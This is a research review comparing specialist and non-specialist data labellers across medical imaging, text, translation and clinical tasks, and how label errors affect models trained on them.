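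| Judging whether a court would enforce a contract clause | A ruling years later, if the clause ever reaches court | Low for unusual clauses |
| Rating the severity of depression from a transcript | Mostly colleagues' opinions | Low, except for learning colleagues' conventions |
| Choosing the funnier of two jokes | Immediate laughter, but only from the comedian's own audience | High if the product has a similar audience |

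Labelling rarely gives raters feedback on their accuracy, because developers have no reference standard for most items. Someone who has labelled for a thousand hours may just have repeated the same mistakes. Gold items, which have known answers, could provide this feedback if the developer showed raters the correct answer soon after each one.

Kahneman and Klein's theory covers intuition, which many labelling jobs don't depend on. For example, a rater who has time to look up a drug's maximum dose doesn't need an intuitive sense of doses. In jobs like this, explicit knowledge can substitute for years of practice. This may partly explain why a qualification predicted accuracy on the wound photographs but years of work did not.

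Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, argued that experts' advantage should be greatest on moderately structured problems. Novices can follow the rules on highly structured problems, and experts have no familiar patterns to recognise on problems with almost no structure. In their experiment on a fairly ill-structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than novices, judged more accurately and agreed more with one another. By this argument, developers waste specialists' time on items that novices could label with a clear checklist, and may also waste it on forecasts that nobody can make accurately.

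### Comparing professionals with one another

Most of these studies compare people who already work in a field, which limits what they can show about lay people. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. For example, height matters a lot for getting into a professional basketball league, but it may only weakly predict who scores most among the players, because nearly all of them are tall.

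The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. Let r be the correlation between expertise and accuracy in the whole population, and u the spread of expertise among professionals as a fraction of its spread in that population. The correlation among professionals alone is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.25, r′ is only 0.18. A researcher who tested twenty such professionals would probably find no significant effect, even though expertise has a strong effect across the whole population.

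Early learning makes the problem worse, because people new to a profession may already have made most of their gains. Lambert and Wertheimer (1988), one of the studies in Spengler's synthesis, compared people with no clinical experience to people with a considerable amount. They found d = 1.71, among the largest effects in the synthesis. With an effect of that size, the experienced person is more accurate in 89% of random pairs, compared with 53% for the synthesis as a whole. One extreme result among 75 studies is weak evidence for the exact figure, but it shows how much the effect can depend on whom researchers compare.

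Political forecasting shows a milder version of the same pattern. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, summarised in *Expert Political Judgment*, more experienced experts were no more accurate than less experienced ones. The experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates, but they barely outperformed a strategy of giving three possible outcomes an equal chance each time. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts, so their advantage also depends on which lay people they are compared with.

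In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives would affect people's effort on a task, and put the same questions to PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. The experts as a group forecast better than the non-experts, but among the experts, accuracy did not correlate with academic rank, citations, field or experience with the setting. These results would support recruiting experts over non-experts, but not using those four measures to choose among experts.

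The experts' advantage disappeared when DellaVigna and Pope scored only whether people put the incentives in the right order. Preference data also record only an order. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a specialist could rate each answer's quality more accurately than a crowd worker and still be no better at choosing between two answers.

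## Experiments in which specialists and non-specialists label the same items

To find out whether specialists label more accurately, researchers have to give specialists and non-specialists the same items and score everyone against the same answers. Several teams have done this, with items ranging from frames of surgical video to restaurant reviews. Specialists had little or no advantage in some of these experiments, but in others crowd workers missed differences that professionals saw clearly.

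### Outlining a kidney

Surgeons removing a kidney tumour by robot could one day use a 3D model laid over the live video, but software must first find the kidney in each frame. In *Automatic Kidney Image Segmentation During Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), Margue, Chandelon and colleagues collected training data for such software by having eight raters outline the kidney in the same 454 frames. A professor of urology with long experience of the operation drew the reference outlines. Before starting, all eight raters studied a guidebook and had to score at least 90% on a kidney-specific test.

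The researchers scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 1,000 pixels each that share 800 pixels score 0.8. The table gives the share of each rater's outlines that scored above 0.8:

| Group | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Junior urologists who regularly assist in the operation | 83.9% | 77.1% |
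| Medical engineers | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Physicians | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| People without surgical or anatomical expertise | 72.3% | 70.0% |

The junior urologists did best on average, but one of them only equalled the engineers, whose background is in the technical side of outlining images. The gap between the two junior urologists (6.8 points) is almost as large as the gap between their average and the physicians' (7.8 points). Margue and colleagues report significant differences between the groups, but their test compares scores on hundreds of images from only two people per group, so it doesn't show that other junior urologists would do as well.

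The result provides little evidence about seniority, partly because it is unclear who the physicians were. Margue and colleagues describe them in the methods section as doctors from other specialties with no expertise in this operation, but in the statistical analysis as senior surgeons. If both descriptions are right, a long surgical career in another field gave the two physicians almost no advantage over raters who knew no anatomy, but if only the first is right, they may not have been senior. Either way, the study did not compare senior with junior urologists, because the only senior urologist was the professor who drew the reference.

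A more senior urologist could hardly have scored higher than the junior urologists, who matched the professor about as closely as the professor's second attempt matched the first. The junior urologists' median Dice coefficient against the professor was 0.95 on all 454 frames. The professor outlined 100 of those frames twice, and the two versions had a median of 0.94. Some of the junior urologists' agreement with the professor could come from shared training, the usual problem when a specialist supplies the reference.

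The groups differed far more in speed than in accuracy. The engineers took 40 seconds per image on average, and the people without surgical or anatomical expertise took 4 minutes 24 seconds. A developer could pay an engineer six times as much per hour and still pay less per outline.

The raters without surgical expertise also outlined frames for the training data, and an expert audited their outlines from nine operations. About 69% of the 5,459 outlines passed a looser test of 70% overlap, but the pass rate ranged from 50% in one operation to 98% in another. This 48-point range is much wider than the 14-point gap between the best and worst of the eight raters, which suggests that the difficulty of the footage mattered more than who outlined it. The audit doesn't separate the raters' work, though, so some of the range may come from differences between them.

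### Solar panels and a double vote for experience

In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) asked 24 students at Ben-Gurion University to find small solar panels in aerial photographs of the Negev desert and trace their edges. Six of the students had worked on professional labelling projects, for 22 months on average. The others had little more than an introductory course. Everyone received a briefing on what the panels look like, how shadows and low contrast can hide them, and which objects resemble them. For the reference standard, one specialist labelled the photographs, a second person reviewed the labels, and four more specialists checked them until all agreed.

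The researchers measured precision, the share of what a rater marked that was solar panel, and recall, the share of the real panels that the rater marked. They found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced raters on either measure, whether the raters were finding panels or tracing them. But with six people in one group and 18 in the other, only a gap of nearly one standard deviation or more would have been significant. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit of experience, though a modest benefit is still possible.

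Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues also tested whether a team's labels improved when the experienced member's vote counted double. Three raters worked separately, and the final outline normally contained every point that at least two of them had marked. In the weighted version, the researchers counted the experienced rater's outline twice and kept the threshold at two votes. Detection didn't change significantly, but precision in tracing fell by 0.10.

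They suggest that the experienced raters were overconfident and marked too much, but their design didn't measure this. Raters stated how confident they were that they had found a panel, but not how confident they were in the edge they drew. The published figures also pool all raters' answers, with high confidence reported for 84% of marked objects. A simpler explanation is that the experienced rater's vote counted twice while the threshold stayed the same, so anything that rater marked went into the final outline, even if both teammates had left it out.

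An invented example shows how much this rule can reduce precision. Suppose a panel covers 100 pixels, and three equally skilled raters each mark a random 90 of them, plus ten stray pixels outside the panel that nobody else marks. An ordinary majority vote includes about 97 panel pixels and no stray ones, so its precision is 100%. Doubling one rater's vote raises the count to about 98 panel pixels but also includes all ten of that rater's stray pixels, so precision drops to 91%. That is close to the fall in the experiment, although no rater in the example is overconfident or less skilled than the others.

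The individual scores did not justify a double vote, because the optimal voting rule gives equal votes to raters of equal accuracy. How the teams worked made a clearer difference than experience did. Teams whose members worked separately and then voted traced panels with 0.12 higher precision than teams whose members corrected one another's work in turn.

Boutin, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Don't overthink it*, found similarly little benefit from experience when they asked people to look for errors in 75 diagrams of business processes. Fifteen business analysts and 15 people who had never used this kind of diagram differed significantly on few measures. The analysts correctly identified more of the error-free diagrams, but they also tended to report more errors that weren't there. This was a weak test of specialisation because analysts needed only one project and 15 hours of work with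 such diagrams to count as experts.

### A task that takes months to learn

Tracing tree roots in photographs of forest soil is harder than tracing solar panels, because twigs, fungal threads and smears of clay can look like roots. In *Variation in forest root image annotation by experts, novices, and AI* (Handy, Carter and colleagues, 2024), eight people traced the live roots in the same 30 photographs. Three had each labelled more than 1,000 root images over at least eight years. The other five had each labelled fewer than 50, although one had spent over 500 hours handling real roots.

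The inexperienced raters typically traced slightly more than the experienced ones, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they occasionally traced far too much. On an average photograph, the inexperienced raters' longest and shortest totals were 23.4 mm apart, compared with 9.2 mm for the experienced raters.

One novice then spent three months tracing root images as a research technician and labelled the same 30 photographs again. The novice's average traced length fell from 21.9 mm per photograph to 8.4 mm, compared with 8.7 mm for the experienced raters' majority decision on each possible root. After a year in the job, the novice's average was 10.6 mm, not significantly different from the average at three months.

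This is one person, and a similar average length doesn't prove that the technician traced the same roots as the specialists. Still, the sharp early change followed by a plateau supports the idea that people learn most at the start, and three months is a small fraction of the experienced raters' eight years. The two most experienced raters also agreed with each other slightly less (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the two least experienced did (0.65).

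### Labelling text

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known argument for using crowd workers to label text. It compared existing specialist labels for five language tasks with ten labels per item collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

In one task, raters scored 100 news headlines for six emotions, such as anger and joy. Snow and colleagues correlated each rater's scores with the average scores of a panel of specialists. When testing a specialist, they left that specialist's own scores out of the panel average. The average correlation was 0.58 for a single specialist and 0.42 for a single crowd worker. Averaging the scores of four crowd workers raised the crowd correlation to 0.59. All 7,000 crowd labels for this task cost $2.

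The number of crowd workers needed to match one specialist varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but surprise took nine, and ten were not quite enough for fear.

On another task, raters chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. The crowd's majority differed from the official answer only once, when nine of the ten workers voted against it. The official answer was wrong, because the specialists' labels identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company. But Snow and colleagues deliberately picked tasks that they expected non-specialists to find natural and easy to learn, so their results don't show how a crowd would handle a technical subject.

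In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and students label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, using a simple and a harder version of the task. In the simple version, they chose which topics a sentence covered, such as food or service, and whether the opinion of each was positive, negative, neutral or conflicting. In the harder version, they also marked the exact words that named the thing under review.

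The table shows how well raters in each group agreed with one another, measured by F1. For two raters, F1 is twice the number of labels they share, divided by the total number they gave. It works like the Dice coefficient, but with labels instead of pixels.

| Raters | Topic and opinion | Topic, opinion and exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79% | 32% |
| Students | 63% | 51% |
| Two specialists, on a separate set of 924 sentences | 87% | 72% |

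The students' low score on the simple version comes largely from two people who misread the instructions and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". On the harder version, crowd workers often marked overly long stretches of text or split one phrase into several labels. None of these mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about restaurants. The specialists knew the conventions of this kind of labelling, but even they had to refine the rules as they went, for example to decide whether a job title counts as something being reviewed.

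Donhauser and colleagues didn't report how accurate each group's labels were. They measured this indirectly by training models on each group's labels and testing them on the specialists' separate set. Models trained on a specialist's labels beat those trained on the crowd's by 0.1 to 1.3 points on the simple version and by 4.8 to 12.7 points on the harder one.

That comparison favours the specialist, a PhD student, because the student reviewed existing labels from a dataset they had helped to curate, while the crowd workers had no existing labels to correct. The student left 1,333 labels unchanged, revised 92 and removed ten.

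In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared a crowd's hate-speech labels with one specialist's. Six crowd workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether comments on German political TikTok videos were hostile to immigrants. The specialist then labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them.

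The specialist disagreed with the crowd majority on 14 comments, and the crowd workers were themselves split on 11 of them. The specialist agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the 81 comments where the workers were unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the 39 where they were split. If Hakimi and colleagues had sent only those 39 to the specialist and kept the crowd's labels for the rest, the final labels would have matched the specialist's on 117 of the 120 comments, and the specialist would have needed only about a third of the time.

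These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, because no independent answer showed who was right about the disputed comments. They also depend on the questions asked. In an early trial, crowd workers answered a single question about hostility and barely agreed beyond chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18. In the next trial, Hakimi and colleagues asked two questions, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. Agreement was then 0.49 on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

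### Ophthalmologists and retina specialists

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which doctors check for in photographs of the back of the eye. Early signs include microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that may cover only a few pixels. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three general ophthalmologists and three retina specialists each grade the same photographs, of which 1,813 were clear enough to use.

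The retina specialists then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed until they reached a consensus, and this became the reference standard. By that standard, 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease:

| Raters | Diseased photographs caught | Other photographs correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ophthalmologists | 74.9%, 75.2%, 76.4% | 97.9%, 99.1%, 97.5% |
| Individual retina specialists | 74.4%, 74.6%, 82.1% | 99.3%, 99.1%, 99.3% |
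| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |

Two of the three retina specialists caught slightly less disease than any of the ophthalmologists, even though everyone was judged against the specialists' own consensus. The specialists raised fewer false alarms, averaging about 12 each, compared with about 29 per ophthalmologist.

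Voting helped more than specialisation did. The majority vote of the three ophthalmologists caught more disease than the best individual retina specialist, although it also raised more false alarms. The vote caught 83.8% of diseased photographs, compared with the 84.9% expected if the ophthalmologists had missed them independently of one another. This suggests that their misses overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance.

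A majority vote of retina specialists identified nine more of the 210 photographs showing disease than a majority vote of ophthalmologists did. The specialists identified another 25 after discussion. The study treated the result of that discussion as the correct answer, so it doesn't show how many of those 25 were real improvements. The specialists also used the discussion to settle the boundaries between grades, and the ophthalmologists graded without those decisions.

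A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, in 69 cases. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was damage to the eye or an artefact such as dust on the lens. Closer inspection might have prevented many of these errors, since ophthalmologists already know how to recognise microaneurysms.

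### Translators and crowd workers

Crowd workers did much worse at judging translations. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, compared professional translators with crowd workers on texts from a 2020 machine translation competition. The English-to-German set had 1,418 segments of text, each in ten translations, three by people and seven by machines. The raters, all native speakers of the language of the translation, didn't know which was which and scored each segment from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Average scores for five of the ten were:

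| Translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 |
| Human translation P | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine translation, while the crowd ranked two machine translations above human translation P. For Chinese to English, the professionals again ranked both human translations above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh out of ten.

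The crowd workers scored more generously as the translations got worse, as would be expected if they overlooked many of the errors. If they had merely been lenient, they would have raised every score by about the same amount. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research that found crowd workers more accepting of subtle translation errors than professionals were.

Each segment received three professional scores but only one from the crowd. This imbalance can't explain the pattern, because averaging more scores reduces noise but doesn't systematically widen the gap between the scores of good and bad translations.

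Freitag and colleagues used a separate group of professional translators as the reference standard, and this group marked individual errors instead of giving an overall score. A major error usually lowered the score by five points and a minor error by one. This group also ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Both groups of professionals were translators and could share the same tastes, but they used different methods and reached nearly the same ranking. Some automatic scoring programs also matched the reference better than the crowd workers did.

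Professional experience may not be enough if the procedure is poor. A mix of researchers and translators produced the competition's original English-to-German ratings, and they ranked human translation P last. They rated only some of the documents for each system, and the documents differed between systems, so chance may have affected their ranking more.

### Which tasks reward specialisation

Non-specialists did well where a short briefing or a well-designed question could supply the knowledge they lacked. The solar-panel raters learned in one briefing which objects to look for and which to ignore, and the two questions about hate speech spelled out a distinction that a specialist might otherwise have had to make. But a briefing can't teach a crowd worker to translate, and the novice in the root study needed months of practice. Instructions also don't always convey the knowledge raters need.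 Donhauser and colleagues gave their crowd workers guidelines and a video, but the workers still marked phrases inconsistently. The kidney raters, however, had to pass a test before they started, so differences in training may explain part of what looks like a difference between tasks.

Specialists also have a greater advantage when the errors are subtle. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the research supporting crowd workers as judges of translation used older, weaker systems, and may not apply to better ones. Noticing that a fluent sentence changes the meaning of the original takes more skill than spotting a garbled one, which almost any reader can do. If the same is true of chatbots, crowd workers who could reliably rank older models may be unable to rank better ones reliably.

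The benefit also depends on how much the cheaper raters already know. Translators clearly outperformed crowd workers, but individual retina specialists were barely better than individual ophthalmologists, who are already eye doctors. This fits the evidence that people gain most early in their training. However, none of these experiments had lay people, general professionals and subspecialists all label the same items, so the conclusion rests on comparisons between different tasks.

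In most of these experiments, specialists supplied the reference answers, which tends to raise the scores of raters with similar training. This can't fully explain the differences between tasks, because specialists also supplied the reference answers for the solar panels and the eye photographs, where the more experienced or specialised raters had little advantage.

Averaging labels from several non-specialists reduces scattered mistakes but not a bias they share. Four crowd workers could replace a specialist in labelling the emotion of headlines because averaging cancelled much of their error, but averaging could not correct translation ratings, where the crowd consistently overrated the weaker versions. A developer can check for a shared bias by having a specialist label a small sample of the crowd's items and counting the disagreements in each direction. In the hate-speech sample, the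 crowd's majority labelled eight comments hostile that the specialist did not, and the specialist labelled six hostile that the majority did not, so there was no clear bias for a specialist to correct.

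## Experiments that train models on different raters' labels

Developers who buy labels to train a model care more about the model's accuracy than about the labels' accuracy. More accurate labels don't always produce a more accurate model, because the model learns patterns from many examples, and one wrong label matters only if it helps to distort those patterns.

Suppose that 90% of moles with a certain look are malignant, and that raters mislabel a random 20% of all photographs. They will mark 74% of these moles as malignant (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A model that learns the most common label for each look will still classify these moles as malignant, just as it would with perfect labels. The random errors only weaken the signal, so the model needs roughly 2.8 times as many examples at this error rate.

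Training therefore works like a vote among the labels of similar items, so it can't remove a mistake that the raters share. If they label every unpigmented melanoma as benign, the model learns to do so too.

### Random and consistent errors

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, distorted the outlines of brain tumours on MRI scans and trained four networks on the results. Bending every outline at random, by an unrealistically large amount, lowered the networks' Dice scores by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by the same five pixels lowered them by about 10%, and a shift of 30 pixels lowered three of the four networks' scores by about 53%. Cutting randomly sized pieces out of the outlined tumours did not measurably lower the scores, but always cutting off the left side lowered them by 5% to 8%.

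This design understates the harm from random errors, because Vorontsov and Kadoury distorted each outline differently every time they showed it to a network. The networks could average many versions of one outline, whereas a real rater's mistake stays the same throughout training. When the researchers instead swapped outlines between scans at random and left them swapped, the network did much worse than if they had discarded those scans.

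Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, added errors to the labels of a chosen share of 500 heart ultrasound images. Random errors again did surprisingly little harm to the trained network's performance. Consistent errors did more harm, especially when structures were always labelled too small or two structures were merged into one, but the network still performed fairly well until these errors affected more than half the images.

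*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from ratings on an ordered scale and also learns where each step of the scale begins. Systematic shifts in the training ratings barely affected its performance on clean data, while random errors steadily degraded it. Because such a model can correct for consistent errors, a harsh rater who still ranks the answers correctly would do it little harm.

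Random errors can also do more damage than people's mistakes if they are cruder. In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025), a model that looked for signs of epilepsy in brain recordings did worse when 37% of its training labels were randomly corrupted than when it was trained on the raters' original labels, which had a similar error rate. This is probably because the raters' mistakes often looked like real signs of epilepsy.

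Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to which rater to hire. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) simulates three raters who record side effects in a drug trial where the drug's true effect is 1.0. The least accurate rater makes random errors, which shrink the estimated effect to 0.62. The other two are more accurate but miss side effects mainly in one group of patients. Their labels give estimates of 0.37 and 1.43, both further from the truth.

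### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Real raters have consistent habits, and models trained on their labels learn them. *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies* reports that networks trained on five experts' labels reproduced each expert's way of labelling and the pattern of agreement among the experts.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied the effect of inconsistent labels in intensive care. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital had each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records on a five-point scale, from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record contained six measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and the dose of adrenaline. The consultants' labels agreed only modestly (Fleiss' kappa 0.383).

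The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They then ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from a Swiss hospital. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

The models agreed poorly about how ill these patients were. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 across all pairs of models and ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. Agreement was slightly higher for the patients who died (0.28) than for those who left (0.21).

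To measure accuracy, Sylolypavan and colleagues counted A as correct for patients who left alive and E as correct for those who died. By this standard, one consultant's model was right on 337 of the 1,300 departures and 229 of the 1,300 deaths, or 22% overall. Choosing at random between A and E would have scored about 50%, but the models could also answer B, C or D, which were always counted as wrong. One consultant had given an E to only one of the 60 records, so that consultant's model had only one training example of the label counted as correct for deaths.

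A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants did little better, at 25.4%. The researchers then tried a vote among only those consultants whose labels were "learnable", meaning that a model could predict them from the six measurements:

1. They split one consultant's 60 records into five groups.
2. They trained a model on four groups and had it predict the consultant's labels for the fifth, repeating this until each group had been the fifth once.
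3. They calculated how often the predictions matched the consultant's own labels. The results ranged from 50% to 77% across the eleven consultants.
4. They kept the consultants who scored above 70%, took the majority vote of their labels on each record, and trained a new model on the result.

The new model scored 43.8%, better than almost all the single-consultant models. In a second test, with five hourly readings for each of 1,064 patients, the selective vote again beat the full vote, but the margin was small on one of the two main scoring rules.

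Learnability measures whether a consultant labels consistently, not whether the labels are correct. A consultant who answered C for every record would be perfectly learnable, but the labels would be useless. A score based on 60 records also has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points, so consultants just above and just below the 70% line may not have differed in learnability.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also concluded that there may not always be a "super expert" whose labels should settle disagreements. They couldn't test this directly because the data were anonymous, so they didn't know who was most senior. They checked whether the consultants with the most learnable labels also produced the most accurate models. The correlation was 0.51 in the first test, and either 0.64 or −0.51 in the second, depending on the scoring rule. With only eleven consultants, a correlation has to exceed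 about 0.60 to be statistically significant, and one that changes sign with the scoring rule is weak evidence about the consultants.

The outcome was also a proxy, because the consultants had judged how ill a patient was at that moment, not whether the patient would leave or die within the hour. All eleven were senior doctors, so the study can't show whether seniority improves labels. It does show that a developer could get a very different model by training on the labels of a different consultant from the same hospital.

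### Models trained on specialists' and other people's labels

The clearest advantage for specialisation comes from Wood, Kafiabadi and colleagues (2020), in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports*. They trained a program to sort written reports of brain scans into normal and abnormal. One version learned from the labels of a hospital doctor with ten years' experience in neurology and stroke medicine, whom the team had trained for six months. The other learned from the labels of a neuroradiologist, a specialist in brain imaging. The researchers set both versions to catch 90% of the abnormal reports:

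| Source of the training labels | Model accuracy | Normal reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 89.8% | 10.5% |
| Neuroradiologist | 96.4% | 2.3% |

The neurologist's labels matched the neuroradiologists' consensus on 92.7% of reports, close to the 94.9% on which two neuroradiologists agreed with each other. But the neurologist missed 22.8% of abnormal reports, while wrongly flagging only 1.1% of normal ones. Setting both versions of the model to catch 90% of abnormal cases corrects for a general reluctance to call reports abnormal, so the remaining gap probably means the neurologist overlooked particular kinds of abnormality.

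Neuroradiologists from the same team, who had spent six months defining what counted as abnormal, also supplied the test answers, so some of the gap may reflect their shared conventions. Even so, ten years of practice in a related specialty did not make up for the missing specialisation.

On a more visual task, a few months of training were nearly enough. Skandarani, Jodoin and Lalande (2021), in *Deep Learning based Cardiac MRI segmentation*, trained networks to outline parts of the heart, using labels from an expert and two people without medical qualifications. One was a biotechnology technician who received 30 minutes of instruction. The other was a computer scientist who had researched heart scans for four years and received several months of training. The table gives average Dice scores for one of the three networks they tested:

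| Source of the training labels | Left chamber | Heart muscle | Heart muscle, scans from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Computer scientist | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Technician | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The last column is the fairest comparison, because clinicians at the other hospitals, not the training expert, drew the reference outlines. Half an hour of instruction was enough for the technician to outline the left chamber well, but not the heart muscle. Switching to a training formula that better tolerates label errors removed much of the technician's disadvantage and raised the two heart-muscle scores to 0.86 and 0.78.

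The amount of detail in a label can matter more than who supplies it. In *Learning under Distributed Weak Supervision* (2016), networks learned to outline fetal brains. Those trained on an expert's full outlines reached a Dice score of 92.7%. Those trained on rougher marks reached 90.6% when non-experts made the marks and 90.3% when the researchers simulated them from the expert's outlines.

Vizcarra, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a generalizable machine learning workflow for neurodegenerative disease staging*, found no average advantage for specialists. Five specialists and three novices marked tangles of protein, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, in images of brain tissue. The specialists were neuropathologists or researchers with more than ten years' experience. The researchers trained models on each person's marks and tested them on 28 other image regions. The table gives the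 models' average F1 scores:

| Source of the training labels | Early tangles | Mature tangles | Both types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three novices | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Five specialists | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Scores varied much more among the specialists' models (0.25 to 0.48 for both types of tangle) than among the novices' (0.36 to 0.39). Specialists' labels produced the two best models and the three worst. The two specialists whose models scored lowest had used a stricter definition of a mature tangle than their colleagues, so their models may have scored poorly because of that definition rather than because these specialists knew less.

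The comparison has two flaws. A PhD student from the novice group drafted the test labels before an expert corrected them, which may have favoured the novices' models. Each person labelled about 50 image regions, but only 15 were the same for everyone, so some models may have been trained on easier or more useful examples.

Vizcarra and colleagues got better results by combining the output of the eight models trained on different raters' labels. They had the models label a larger set of 487 regions and kept the marks on which several models agreed. A model trained on these marks scored 0.59. Training on only 200 regions that people had corrected by hand raised the score slightly, to 0.62.

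Differences in definition also explain much of the result in *Ossification area localization in pediatric hand radiographs using deep neural networks* (Koitka, Demircioglu and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained a model on non-specialists' marks of the growth regions in 240 X-rays of children's hands. On 89 other X-rays, its F1 was 97.4% against non-specialist marks and 91.9% against a radiologist's. The largest gap was at the knuckles (97.9% against 77.5%), where the medical definition of the region differs for the thumb and middle finger. Without the knuckles, the average gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 2.6. The researchers could have given the non-specialists the medical definition before they started. They didn't train a model on the radiologist's marks, so the study doesn't show whether a specialist's labels would have produced a better model.

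### Fifteen crowd workers and one medical student

Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, compared labels for 975 sentences from medical articles. The raters judged whether a sentence said that one thing causes another, or that a drug treats a disease. The "experts" were third-year medical students, one per sentence, at about $2.00 a sentence. Fifteen crowd workers per sentence cost $0.66 altogether. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and measured their F1:

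| Source of the training labels | "Causes" | "Treats" |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen crowd workers | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| One medical student | 0.638 | 0.832 |
| One crowd worker | 0.483 | 0.811 |

A single medical student was more useful than a single crowd worker, particularly for "causes", but using fifteen crowd workers made up for this at a third of the price. The crowd's advantage over the students was much larger in the quality of the labels than in the performance of the models trained on them. For "causes", the crowd's labels scored 0.907 at their best setting and the students' scored 0.844, yet the two models performed almost equally well.

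The students tended to mark a relation as present because they knew it to be true, even when the sentence didn't state it. For example, one sentence was about the first person to describe the link between haemophilia and a joint disease, and the students marked it as saying that one causes the other. The crowd workers' mistake was to mark a relation that the sentence did express, but between other terms. Fifteen workers were unlikely to all make this mistake on the same sentence.

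The design favoured the crowd in several ways. The crowd's labels were weighted by how clear each sentence was, while the students' labels were only yes or no. The researchers also reported the crowd's results at the cut-off that gave the best model, and they themselves settled disagreements between the crowd and the students. Three students per sentence might have outperformed fifteen crowd workers, but would have cost nine times as much.

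### Early and late labels

Raters may also improve while they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and 15 were teachers, parents and teenagers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

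The researchers combined the raters' votes on the 150 repeated dialogues and used either the early or the late labels to teach language models. They scored each model on the other dialogues by how far the techniques it identified overlapped with those most raters had identified. With 30 labelled examples in its instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using early labels and 0.536 using late ones. With three examples, there was almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained further on the labels, scored 0.268 using early labels and 0.275 using late ones.

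These gains are small and may not reflect greater accuracy. The test labels came from the same 25 people, who may have settled into shared habits by the second round. They had also attended a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, so clearer instructions could explain the gains just as well as practice.

Experts seemed to benefit more from the work than non-experts. Agreement among experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405 on Krippendorff's alpha, while agreement among non-experts stayed at about 0.29. Experts also described more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, up from 2.28 to 3.27 per dialogue, while the non-experts' figure barely changed. But Markiewicz and colleagues pooled both groups' labels for training, so they didn't test whether the experts' labels produced better models.

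### Preference data

No published study appears to have trained one reward model on specialists' preferences and another on ordinary raters' preferences for the same answers. One reason to expect a difference is research, cited in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), suggesting that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters and that only the best labels can improve them further.

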